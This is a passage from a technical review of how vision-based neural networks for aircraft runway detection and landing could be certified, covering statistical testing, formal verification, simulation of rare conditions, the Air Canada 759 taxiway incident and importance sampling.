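| 5% | 79 | 790,000 |
| 1% | 399 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 399,999 | 4 billion |

Dividing the environment into the 640 combinations of light, weather, surface and sun direction counted earlier would take at least 50,560 boxes at an α of 5%, even if every combination were equally easy to find. Developers could render the rare combinations, but the guarantee for snow, for example, would then hold only for rendered snow. The aircraft also has to recognise which group it is in before it can apply the right margin. This is feasible for groups based on distance, but harder for snow, which may itself cause the vision errors.

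### An argument built on a statistical verifier

In a 2023 paper, Durand, Dubois and Moss try to build a complete certification argument for vision-based landing from statistical testing. They treat the network as a black box, much as engineers do when qualifying hardware, and judge it by its performance over the operational design domain (ODD). Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was at Stanford University.

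The argument begins with a conventional safety assessment. In the example, failing to detect the runway is a major failure, which leads to DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The limit can be this loose because conventional software checks the network's output and other position sources back it up. The applicant then describes the ODD as a set of parameters, each with a probability distribution, and keeps a certification set of real images that the developers never see. After training, engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer and estimate the converted version's probability of failure over the ODD.

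For this last step, Durand and colleagues use Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that Moss and others had developed. It runs the detector on simulated images at a few points in the ODD and fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, that predicts success or failure everywhere else. It uses the surrogate to choose the next points to simulate, mostly ones that matter for the estimate. It then adds up the predicted failures, weighted by how likely each condition is. Unlike random testing, this method can deliberately simulate a rare condition and still weight it by its likelihood, provided that the condition is one of the parameters.

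The demonstration uses two parameters, the angle of the descent path and the distance to the runway. Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped the algorithm after 33 iterations, with an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. They use this result to show an applicant's options. Developers could improve the network in the regions where it fails, or the applicant could narrow the ODD. In the example, switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway would meet the limit. They also propose flying some of the simulated test points to check the simulator and the predicted boundary between success and failure.

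One weakness is that the limit applies to whole approaches, but the algorithm samples single positions. An approach that starts 4 nautical miles out passes through every distance on the way in. Durand and colleagues draw the distance from a bell curve centred on the runway, with a standard deviation of 1.5 nautical miles and a cut-off at 4. A detector that never found the runway beyond 3.5 nautical miles would therefore have a failure probability of about 1.2%, although it would fail at some point in every approach. Only 18% of the samples lie beyond 2 nautical miles, whereas an aircraft flying in from 4 at constant speed spends half its time there. Missing the runway that far out may do no harm, but then the requirement should state how close to the runway, and for how long, a missed detection counts as a failure. Simulating whole approaches would give an estimate of the failure probability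 per approach.

The small number of simulations raises another doubt. The algorithm picks three new points in each iteration, so 33 iterations give about 100 simulated positions. If those positions had been chosen at random and the detector had succeeded at all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3%. The surrogate can support a lower estimate because it relies on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results, which is safer for distance and descent angle than for snow. The estimate would miss a failure region that falls between the sampled points, and Durand and colleagues give a single figure without an upper confidence limit. If the ODD is narrowed after seeing where the detector fails, the same points cannot independently confirm the new boundary.

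They simplify the problem in a defensible way by training on every runway where the aircraft is expected to operate, at 65 airports, plus alternates for diversions. They call this "healthy" overfitting. It removes much of the doubt about unfamiliar runways but limits the approval to a list of airports. It does not help when a familiar runway looks different under snow or after resurfacing.

The demonstration draws distance and descent angle independently. A later method, published by Christensen and colleagues in 2026, uses recorded data to determine which combinations belong in the ODD. This could keep the search away from impossible situations, although the verifier would still need the frequency of each combination. The X-Plane detector performed poorly in the LARD 2.0 experiments, also from 2026, which suggests that a failure boundary found in one simulator may not hold in another or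 with a real camera. An applicant could run the verifier with several renderers to see whether the boundary moves.

Durand and colleagues argue that auditors need to trace only the finished model and the certification set, and that keeping records of the training data is good practice but perhaps not critical. This would be convincing if tests on real landings alone could establish the failure rate. But establishing a rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach takes about 30,000 independent landings without a failure, and their certification set comes from nine flights. Their estimate therefore depends on the simulator and the surrogate, and an authority that doubts either has reason to ask for the training records too.

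## Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, including images the network has never processed. The developer defines a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program tries to prove that the output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a runway detector, X might contain every version of one photograph with its brightness changed by up to 1%, and Y might contain every box that overlaps the runway well enough. A successful proof rules out every failure within X, including those so rare that random testing would almost never find them.

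Engineers already use such methods on conventional avionics. In *Formal verification of high-dimensional Machine Learning (ML) based systems*, Cohen writes that they improved certification in past aerospace projects but that runway detection is a significant challenge. The difficulty lies partly in the calculation and partly in specifying X.

### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity through the network. Take two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with grass g at 0.3 and runway paint p at 0.8, and let each vary by 0.1. Then g lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and p between 0.7 and 0.9. A neuron subtracts one from the other and applies a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

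d = max(0, p − g).

The lowest difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the highest is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. If the neuron also subtracted a constant 0.4, the range would be −0.1 to 0.3 before the ReLU and 0 to 0.3 after it. In both cases the bounds are exact.

The bounds are no longer exact in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes s = max(0, p + g), which lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and a neuron in the following layer adds d and s. IBP adds their bounds and gets 1.2 to 2.0, but d + s equals 2p, which lies between 1.4 and 1.8. A sum of 1.2 would require the brightness g of the same patch of grass to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.2 in the other.

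The range is now twice as wide as it should be. If another neuron computes s − d, and two more layers repeat the same operations on the results, IBP gives a range of 1.6 to 4.8 for a quantity that lies between 2.8 and 3.6, which is four times too wide. The network would meet a requirement that its output be above 2, but IBP could not prove it, so a failed proof of this kind is not evidence of a fault.

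Tighter methods such as CROWN bound each value with formulas in the original pixels, so g would cancel out. They lose precision at any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, because they replace its bend with straight lines. Complete methods check both cases for each of these ReLUs, so n of them can require checking 2ⁿ combinations.

### Keypoints that must not move

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applied a complete verifier called VENUS to a keypoint network that Boeing designed and trained for landing. The network has 75 layers, about 2 million weights and 1.6 million non-linear elements. The software shrinks a 4,000 × 3,096 pixel photograph to a 112 × 112 greyscale image, and the network produces a map for each of 16 points on the runway and its markings. The pixel with the highest value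 in each map is the predicted position of that point.

The verifier had to prove that none of the 16 positions moves by even one pixel. Kouvaros and colleagues picked 20 images at random and set a limit of three hours for each problem.

| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
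| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise in each pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise in each pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 0.0039, so the largest brightness change is about 13 steps, which is slight but realistic. The verifier proved nothing when the noise was a quarter of one camera step. It proved all 20 cases at a noise level so low that 32-bit arithmetic would round the noise away in any pixel brighter than a quarter of full scale. Brightness changes are much easier to verify because a single number changes the whole image, while noise changes 12,544 pixels independently. When Kouvaros and colleagues confined noise of 0.01 to squares around the keypoints, the verifier succeeded on all the images with squares of size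 2 and on none with squares of size 64.

Developers can use the counterexamples, many of which look identical to the original photograph, to find weak points in the network. The property treats every counterexample as a failure, though some are less serious than others. For example, two neighbouring pixels in a map may be almost tied for the highest value, so a tiny change can move the prediction from one to the other. This is an error of about 36 pixels in the full-size photograph, which may matter much less than a jump to another marking.

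A proof of this property also does not show that the prediction is right, because the verifier compares the network's predictions on altered images with its own prediction on the unchanged image. A network that wrongly puts a runway corner on the shoulder would pass if it kept the corner there when the image was altered. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but they are all variations of one photograph. Even if the property is proved for all 20 photographs in a random sample, the upper limit on the share of photographs for which it fails is still 14%.

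### Boxes that must keep overlapping the runway

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) studies the detector instead, requiring the predicted box to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. Existing tools can bound the positions of the box's four sides, but turning those bounds into a bound on IoU raises the same difficulty as the grass pixel.

Suppose the true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and each side of the predicted box may be off by up to 10. In the worst case, the predicted box shrinks to 80 × 80, and the IoU is 6,400 / 10,000, or 0.64. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible overlap, 6,400, with the largest possible predicted box, 14,400, although no single box has both. The result is 6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400), or 0.36, and the proof fails. Cohen and colleagues showed that IoU always falls as a side moves away from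 its true position. The worst box therefore has every side at one end of its range, and their program only has to check those combinations.

The network takes a 256 × 256 pixel colour image and returns one box. Its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer, but bounds can loosen through only six layers. The test images are 40 synthetic views of Reykjavik's domestic airport from LARD, in clear weather, at distances of about 0.6 to 2 km. The table gives the share of boxes proved when CROWN bounds their sides.

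| Change to the image | Largest change | With interval arithmetic for IoU | With exact bounds for IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise in each pixel | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

With plain IBP through the network, the program proved no boxes stable. The exact IoU calculation took negligible time compared with bounding the network. The percentages are only a rough guide, because those for noise and brightness correspond to 36 images and those for contrast to 97, not the stated 40.

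An IoU of 0.5 is a weak requirement for landing, since a box that covers only half the runway can reach it. Zouzou and colleagues use a stricter rule, that the box must cover the whole runway. A verifier could check this more easily than IoU, by comparing the worst position of each side of the box with the runway's edge. Cohen and colleagues also call their network a toy model. Detectors such as YOLO propose many boxes and then discard duplicates, a step that Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

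To cover both stages, Cohen and colleagues compare their limits with those of Kouvaros and colleagues and take the smaller, which for noise is 10⁻⁸. They call this combination naive, and it would not be a proof for a real system, because the keypoint network's input is a crop that depends on the box. Moving the box changes the crop far more than the noise does, and the verifier would have to include all those crops in the keypoint network's input set.

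### From keypoints to pose

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises the Boeing study for examining the network in isolation and for using changes too slight to be realistic. Luo and Liu (2026) develop the approach further in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. They start from the largest acceptable pose error and work back to the keypoint errors it allows. Several small keypoint errors can cancel or add up, so a method that checks each keypoint separately must give each one a small allowance that is safe whatever the errors in the others.

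The example uses a camera looking at a parked aircraft rather than a runway. The network has 39 layers and about 660,000 weights, and it locates 23 keypoints in images of 64 × 64 pixels. The input set consists of a photograph, up to four copies with people or vehicles pasted in, and every weighted average of these images. With one object beside the aircraft and a tolerance of 10° in each angle and 4, 4 and 20 m in position, the joint method proved 199 of 200 cases, while separate checks proved 95. With half the tolerance, the joint method proved 196 of 198 and separate checks proved none. At these tolerances, average times ranged from about 11 seconds to about four minutes on a server with eight graphics cards.

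With a tenth of the original tolerance, the joint method proved only 10 of 97 cases, although 86 passed a test on 100 random images from the set. The proofs also cover only keypoint errors, not pose errors, because Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to convert between the two. The number of keypoints also affects that conversion. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), which concerns monitoring in flight, the bound on undetected error along the approach at a distance of 1 km falls from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20.

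The input set is more realistic than noise, but it includes some unrealistic images and omits some realistic ones. If one copy shows a truck on the left and another shows it on the right, their average shows two half-transparent trucks, and no image in the set shows a solid truck in the middle.

### Proofs from camera geometry

Another approach is to calculate what the camera could capture from each position. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) reduce the runway to its two edge lines and the image to black and white. They write the camera's geometry as a neural network with hand-chosen weights, so that verification tools can bound its output.

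One program divides the possible aircraft states, meaning position and pitch, into small regions. For each region, it calculates every pixel that the runway's edge lines could light up. When an image arrives, the program blanks out all other pixels and checks whether the remaining ones form lines that could be the runway seen from that region. The region that passes must contain the aircraft. An ordinary trained network then estimates the state. If the estimate falls outside the region, the system uses the region's centre instead. Because this geometric check limits the harm the network's errors can do, the network itself does not need a proof.

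The error is at most 4 × L × δ, where δ is half the width of a region, measured by the positions of the lines' endpoints in the image. L is the largest change in the aircraft's state for a given change in the image. L is large far from the runway, where a single pixel can correspond to a kilometre.

The bound relies on the assumptions that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that nothing disturbs the pixels near the runway's edges. A parallel runway violates the first assumption, and snow or glare across an edge can violate the second.

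Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so picks out edges. Preparing 27 regions for images of 640 × 480 pixels took about nine hours on a laptop processor, with the sideways position held fixed. They collected 1,320 images and report errors for two, both within the bound. They do not report the share of images for which the assumptions held. A real approach would need far more regions. Dividing each of the four quantities into fifty steps would give 6.25 million regions, which would take the same laptop about 240 years to prepare at the same speed.

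Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, reduce the computation required and extend the method to all six pose parameters, without using a trained network. In a simulated landing with the runway number 30 as the target, their program divided the poses into 5,979 boxes and prepared them in 1.9 hours. For each image, it then discarded the boxes that could not have produced that image and used the corners of the digits to narrow the rest. In tests on 100 random poses, the remaining region always contained the true pose.

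The method took an average of 2.8 seconds per image, during which an aircraft at 70 m/s flies about 200 m. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster programming language to reduce this time. The remaining set averaged 0.16% of the original volume, but a six-dimensional set shrinks that much if every range narrows to only 34% of its original width. The method also worked on 138 real images of a road sign with up to 1% of the pixels wrong. However, the target must be clearly visible, and the noise must not erase its edges.

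### Fog, glare and unfamiliar markings

Every input set so far comes from a formula. For uniform fog, textbooks offer one too:

pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog brightness.

Here t is the share of light that reaches the camera. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so with a visibility of 10 km, t at 2 km is 0.05^(2/10), or about 0.55. Even in weather that pilots would call good, the runway has lost 45% of its contrast at that distance. Cohen and colleagues proved 38% of boxes for a change of only 3%. Only one quantity varies, so a verifier could cover the whole range in small steps. The bigger problem is that the formula oversimplifies fog. Real fog is patchy, forms haloes around lights and makes the camera adjust its exposure, and engineers have no agreed description of every image that counts as fog.

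Glare is even harder to describe because it depends on the water, the pavement, the sun and the lens. The developer would also have to describe unfamiliar markings before anyone knew to expect them.

Engineers can define the set of images to verify by training a second network, a generator, to produce a runway image from a pose and a few numbers that control its appearance. They then join the generator to the perception network and verify the pair over ranges of those inputs. This set has perhaps ten dimensions instead of thousands, and can include shadows or worn paint. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have tested such learned image models only on samples. If a generator cannot produce images with snow on the markings, a proof that uses it does not cover that condition.

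Engineers therefore have to validate that the model can produce a close enough match for every real image in the ODD. With a geometric model, they can measure the lens and survey the markings, and Ladner and colleagues can include the remaining uncertainty in their calculation. Engineers still have to show that the edges will be visible. With a learned generator, they would compare real photographs with the closest images it can produce, and the proof would have to cover every image that differs from a generated one by up to the largest mismatch. A mismatch of 0.01 in each pixel, or about three camera steps, is ten times the noise at which VENUS proved nothing for the Boeing network.

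The photographs are also only a sample. Showing that fewer than 1 landing in 100,000 falls outside the model would again take about 300,000 independent landings without a mismatch. After retraining the perception network, developers would have to repeat the proof, but they could at least reuse the comparison with photographs.

### Which objectives a proof can serve

Local proofs fit best with the part of EASA's robustness objectives that concerns small disturbances, and with sensitivity, one of the FAA's six characteristics. An applicant could state the largest sensor noise and brightness error, then report the number of test images for which the verifier proved the output acceptable. For those images, the proof is stronger evidence than a thousand tests with random noise.

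A proof about how the network behaves on images close to one photograph does not help with EASA's data objectives, because it gives no information about conditions absent from the dataset. It also does not supply the generalisation bound that EASA asks for, which concerns new images. A proof can cover adverse conditions such as a dirty lens only if the applicant can justify an input set for them. Each proof applies to particular weights, so if engineers round the weights for the aircraft's computer, they must verify the converted network or bound its difference from the original.

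Even for sensor noise, existing proofs fall short of what an applicant would need. Cohen and colleagues could prove 28% of boxes for their toy detector at a noise level of just over a fifth of one camera step. Proofs for brightness changes are closer to practical use, since VENUS proved 16 of 20 cases for a change of 13 steps on an industrial-size network.

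## Simulated and degraded images of rare conditions

Nobody has defined a mathematical set that contains every image of fog or glare, so proofs do not yet cover those conditions. Developers can still test the network on photographs from difficult landings or images from a simulator and count the errors. To turn the counts into a failure rate for landings, they also need to know how often each condition occurs and how closely the simulator imitates it.

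### How each condition misleads a network

| Condition | What changes in the image | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | The sun saturates pixels, the lens adds bright streaks, and automatic exposure darkens everything else | The detector misses the runway, or the keypoint network follows a streak |
| Wet surface | Water reflects the sky and nearby lights | Markings disappear, and reflections form false edges |
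| Snow | Snow hides the markings and the pavement edge | The network marks the edges of the strip that ploughs have cleared |
| Patchy fog | Part of the runway fades | The network places the far corners too close |
| Night | Points of light replace visible surfaces | The network finds no pavement, or joins unrelated lights into a runway |
| Worn or temporary markings | Paint is missing, or old and new markings appear together | The network locates the wrong threshold |
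| Closed runway | Very little | The network accurately locates a runway that the aircraft must not use |
| Parallel taxiway | A second long paved strip appears | The network locates the wrong surface |

Wet runways are difficult partly because a landing aircraft views them at a shallow angle. At 3°, a smooth film of water reflects about 70% of the light that strikes it, so the camera records mostly reflected sky and little of the paint underneath. Grooves and rough pavement break up the film, so the reflections form a patchwork that changes as the aircraft moves.

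Patchy fog can hide the far part of a runway and leave the rest clear, so that the runway looks too short. From 6,000 m away on a 3° path, the far end of a 3,000 m runway appears about 16 pixels above the near end. If fog hides the far half, the visible pavement spans only about 10 pixels, and a network that marks the edge of the fog as the runway's end misplaces the far corners by more than 6 pixels. Software that inferred height from this apparent length would estimate about 200 m instead of 330 m. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, the position of the near end in the image still gives 330 m, so comparing the two heights could expose the error.

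Temporary markings can cause an error that comparing the network's pose estimate with the navigation database would not reveal. Suppose workers are repairing the first 300 m of a runway and have painted a temporary threshold beyond it. If the network locates the old threshold, which is still visible, its pose estimate agrees with the database, but the aircraft is guided to touch down 300 m too early. On a 3° path, that puts the aircraft about 16 m too low.

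A closed runway may look almost the same as an open one. In the United States, airports can mark a temporary closure with a flashing white X about 6 m across. In images from the LARD 2.0 camera, the X would be less than one pixel wide from 6,000 m away and about three pixels wide from 2,000 m. The X is lit for 2.5 seconds and then dark for 2.5 seconds, so half the images would not show it.

### Air Canada 759

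On the night of 7 July 2017, an Airbus A320 from Toronto almost landed at San Francisco on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018). The sky was clear and visibility was 10 miles.

San Francisco has two parallel runways in the direction of landing, 28L on the left and 28R on the right. Taxiway C runs to the right of 28R. The airport had closed 28L for construction at 23:00 and switched off its lights about 12 minutes later. The flight should have landed at 23:03 but was running late. Both pilots had received notice of the closure, but neither had it in mind during the approach, and the captain had never seen 28L dark. They expected two runways and intended to land on the right-hand one. The captain mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway.

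The lights on the ground reinforced the mistake. The flashing red beacons of the aircraft waiting in line resembled approach lighting. The closure marker on 28L faced aircraft approaching 28L, so it was outside the crew's direct view. The pilots remembered seeing green centreline lights, which are used on taxiways, but these did not change their minds. The NTSB attributes that to expectation bias, the tendency to fit what one sees to what one expects, and to fatigue; the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

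The crew could have used the 28R localiser as a check, but this was the only approach in the airline's A320 database for which pilots had to tune the frequency by hand, and the first officer missed the step. At a height of 300 feet, the crew asked the controller about lights on the runway, and he confirmed, correctly, that 28R was clear. They began to climb away at 89 feet, but the aircraft sank to about 60 feet as it passed over the second airliner in the queue.

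A runway detector has no direct counterpart to a tired crew's expectations, but a camera would have recorded the same lights. Taxiway C is 75 feet wide and runway 28R is 200 feet wide, so in daylight a check of apparent width could distinguish them. That night, the second and third aircraft in the queue had wingspans of about 200 feet, so their wingtip lights were about as far apart as the runway's edges, and a width check could have accepted them as those edges.

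The circumstances were also connected, because the closure of 28L both removed a lit runway and added lights to a taxiway. Departing aircraft that would normally have used taxiway F were queuing on taxiway C. Nine aircraft had flown the same approach since the closure and landed normally, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety in such a situation. The Delta crew who landed four minutes earlier had also been unsure which surface was the runway. They confirmed it using the aircraft's lateral navigation guidance and then, at about 300 feet, the painted runway number.

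### Scores on difficult photographs

The LARD dataset includes a small set of real images that its creators selected by hand as edge cases. *YOLO-RWY* (2024), which presents a modified YOLOv8 detector, gives separate scores for these and for ordinary ("nominal") real images. Each score is mAP averaged over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so it falls when a detector misses a runway or draws an inaccurate box. The designers trained both detectors only on synthetic images, except in the last row, where they continued training on more synthetic images and then on the ordinary real ones.

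| Detector and image width in pixels | Synthetic | Ordinary real | Edge-case real |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, 640 | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| YOLO-RWY, 640 | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| YOLO-RWY, trained at 640, tested at 1,280 | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |
| YOLO-RWY, trained and tested at 1,280 | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 |
| YOLO-RWY, 640, with further training | – | – | 0.582 |

YOLO-RWY's score drops by 0.149 from synthetic to ordinary real images, and by another 0.198 from ordinary to edge-case real images. Using larger test images raises both real-image scores, but they then differ by 0.227, so low resolution alone does not explain the edge-case losses.

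To prepare the network for bad conditions, the designers randomly altered some of its training images. The alterations included artificial rain, snow, fog, shadow, sun flare, blur and colour changes. They raised the edge-case score only from 0.393 to 0.413. Further training that included ordinary real photographs raised it to 0.582, although few of those photographs would have shown bad weather. Much of the edge-case loss may therefore come from unfamiliarity with real cameras rather than from the weather. Alternatively, the ordinary and edge-case images may share airports or cameras, which would make the edge cases easier after training on the ordinary images.

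The edge-case test set is probably small. Ducoffe and colleagues describe a release of LARD with 103 real images. *YOLO-RWY* reports a combined score for all real images in some configurations, and each time it lies about a sixth of the way from the ordinary score to the edge-case score. If scores combine roughly in proportion to the number of images, about a sixth of the real images are edge cases. In a set of 103, that would be about 17 images, and a single missed runway could lower the edge-case score by about 0.06, nearly the full difference between YOLOv8n and YOLO-RWY.

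Distance to the runway matters at least as much as conditions. On ordinary real images from 80 to 160 seconds before landing, YOLO-RWY scored nearly eight times as high as YOLOv8n, which must have scored below 0.13 because no score can exceed 1. On edge-case images from the same interval, YOLO-RWY scored slightly lower than YOLOv8n.

The edge cases include rain, snow, fog, backlight and low light, but *YOLO-RWY* does not give a score for each, so an applicant cannot tell whether the network works in rain but fails in snow. More suitable data is slowly appearing. *SLIM-Net* introduces AeroRun, a set of runway images in different weather conditions, and a compact network for detecting runways in them. For night landings, Wang, Zhao and Cao combine visible and infrared images in *Visual Navigation Algorithm for Night Landing of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*. They found that ordinary detectors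 still had difficulty finding the runway in the brightened, combined images, so they modified a detector to do it.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A simulator can try thousands of variations, but most random ones are harmless. Adaptive stress testing searches instead for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. If the disturbances are independent, the likelihood of a sequence is the product of their individual probabilities:

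p(a₁) × p(a₂) × p(a₃) × …

The search algorithm adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and subtracts a large penalty if the simulation ends without a failure. The penalty is smaller the closer the simulation came to a failure. The algorithm therefore finds some way to make the system fail and then looks for more likely ways.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied this to taxiing rather than landing. In the X-Plane 11 simulator, a Cessna rolled along a runway at 5 m/s while a camera on its wing took one image per second. Software reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a small network converted those into a rudder command. In 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was always within about 1 m of the centreline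 after 20 seconds.

They then allowed small changes to every pixel. Searching over all 128 pixels at each step would have taken too long, so they used Marabou, a formal verification tool, to find the change of a given strength that would turn the rudder furthest left or right. The search algorithm then only had to choose a strength and a direction for each image. It built a tree of possible sequences of these choices and spent most of its trials on the promising branches. A trial counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline.

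On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027. It found a failure that took 26 images with changes of 0.028, and one that took 11 images with changes of 0.04. At 0.035, the algorithm caused a failure by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left, because pushing it steadily left was not enough. Julian and colleagues call this failure non-obvious. When they replaced Marabou with 5,000 random changes per image at the same strength, the aircraft never went more than 5 m off the centreline.

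The failures also showed that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the sequence from different starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the pavement otherwise. Developers could respond by training the network on more images from the gaps or by adding a camera on the other wing.

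What counts as "most likely" depends on the probabilities the engineers assign. The published likelihoods correspond to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a change of 0.04 is four standard deviations from the mean. The chance of a change at least that strong in a given direction is about 3 in 100,000. If each image changes independently, the chance of 11 such changes in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰. But if one shadow or smear on the lens affects all 11 images with the same strength, the chance is again about 3 in 100,000. Neither figure is a failure rate, because real shadows rarely match the most harmful pattern a verifier can construct. The search is good at finding weaknesses, but its likelihoods should not be used in a safety assessment.

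Engineers can also search over scenes instead of pixels. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes work by Boeing and a team at Berkeley on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's offset and heading from the centreline. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not know in advance which conditions were missing. The team used the VerifAI software to search six parameters of the scene, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. A failing scene is easier to act on than a failing pattern of pixels, because engineers can describe it, render similar scenes and retrain the network. When retraining the network, the two teams kept the number of images the same, so that any improvement would come from a better choice of images.

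For landing, a search could vary how a fog bank drifts or when the sun enters the picture. Running the search with the Kalman filter and the autopilot in the loop would let it find errors that last long enough to get past the filter.

### Weighting the results by frequency

Importance sampling provides the estimate of frequency that such a search lacks. Developers simulate rare conditions far more often than they occur and then give each result a smaller weight. If f(x) is the probability of situation x in operation and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

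failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(x) × f(x) / q(x),

where n is the number of simulated approaches, and I(x) is 1 if the approach fails and 0 if it does not.

Take again the snow that partly covers the markings in 1 landing in 10,000. Developers simulate 2,000 approaches, half of them in this snow, and 50 of the snowy ones fail. Snow has a probability of 0.0001 in operation and 0.5 in the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 1/5,000. The estimate is

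(50 × 1/5,000) / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per landing.

Developers would need about ten million randomly chosen landings to see 50 failures in snow. Chance still has a moderate effect on the result. If 50 of 1,000 snowy approaches fail, the 95% range for snow's contribution is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate covers only the snow. Each ordinary approach has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 2 / 2,000, or 0.001, which is 200 times the contribution of snow. Even if none of the 1,000 ordinary approaches fails, the upper limit on their failure rate is about 0.3%. Developers need far more tests to show that the rate in ordinary conditions is lower, and importance sampling can reduce that number only if they know which ordinary landings are risky.

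The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of snow. If snow covers the markings in 1 landing in 1,000, the correct weight is 1/500 and the estimate becomes 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times the total allowance of 10⁻⁵ rather than half of it. If the true frequency is 1 in 100,000, the estimate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A tenfold error in the frequency therefore produces a tenfold error in the estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but would not correct this error.

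Multiplying the frequencies of two rare conditions can greatly underestimate how often they occur together if one causes the other. Suppose one runway of a parallel pair is closed in 1 night landing in 100, and a queue of aircraft lights up the neighbouring taxiway in 1 in 100. An engineer who treats these as independent would estimate that both occur in 1 landing in 10,000. If the closure causes the queue, as it did at San Francisco, they occur together in up to 1 landing in 100, and the estimate is up to 100 times too low. The frequency of a combination therefore has to come from records of that combination.

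### Conditions that nobody put in the simulator

All these methods are limited by the simulator, which contains only what someone thought to include. A search can combine those elements in ways no engineer expected and find weaknesses no one would have listed, such as the gap between two painted dashes. But it can't find a failure caused by temporary floodlights if the simulator doesn't include them.

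Incident records supply some of the details needed to simulate rare conditions. Besides the San Francisco case, the NTSB mentions several landings in the wrong place. In Seattle in 2015, a Boeing 737 landed on a taxiway in daylight and good weather. At Pullman, Washington, in 2017, the runway lights were out of service, and a crew landed on the parallel taxiway after mistaking its blue edge lights for dim white ones. Crews also landed at the wrong airport near Wichita in 2013 and near Branson, Missouri, in 2014, both at night. Each of these landings could be simulated with the same surface, lighting and neighbouring runways.

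Such records describe what misleads people, but a network may fail in situations that no pilot would find confusing and so none would report. Many landings in confusing conditions also end normally and leave no detailed record. Even after the San Francisco incident, newer sound overwrote the cockpit voice recording before senior airline officials learned how serious the event was.

Engineers can compile a systematic hazard list without relying on past events. They list the things a camera can see, such as pavement edges, threshold bars, runway lights, approach lights, closure markers, neighbouring surfaces, other aircraft and work equipment. They then ask what would happen if each were missing, partly hidden, duplicated, displaced or unusually bright. Eight objects and five changes give 40 entries. Pullman corresponds to the entry "runway lights, missing". San Francisco combines at least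 three entries: the missing lights of 28L, the aircraft on the taxiway and the floodlights of the construction site. Changing three of the eight objects at once, each in one of the five ways, gives 7,000 combinations.

Simulating all of them is possible but slow. Developers would need 413,000 approaches to run 59 without a failure for each combination, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. At 800 images per approach, that makes 330 million images. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to generate roughly 30,000 images from each source. At that speed, one computer would take between 19 and 50 years, so developers would need hundreds of machines or a way to skip combinations that are impossible or harmless. The list also covers only the objects and changes that the engineers wrote down. It helps a reviewer spot omissions, but nobody can prove that it is complete.

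### Checking the simulator itself

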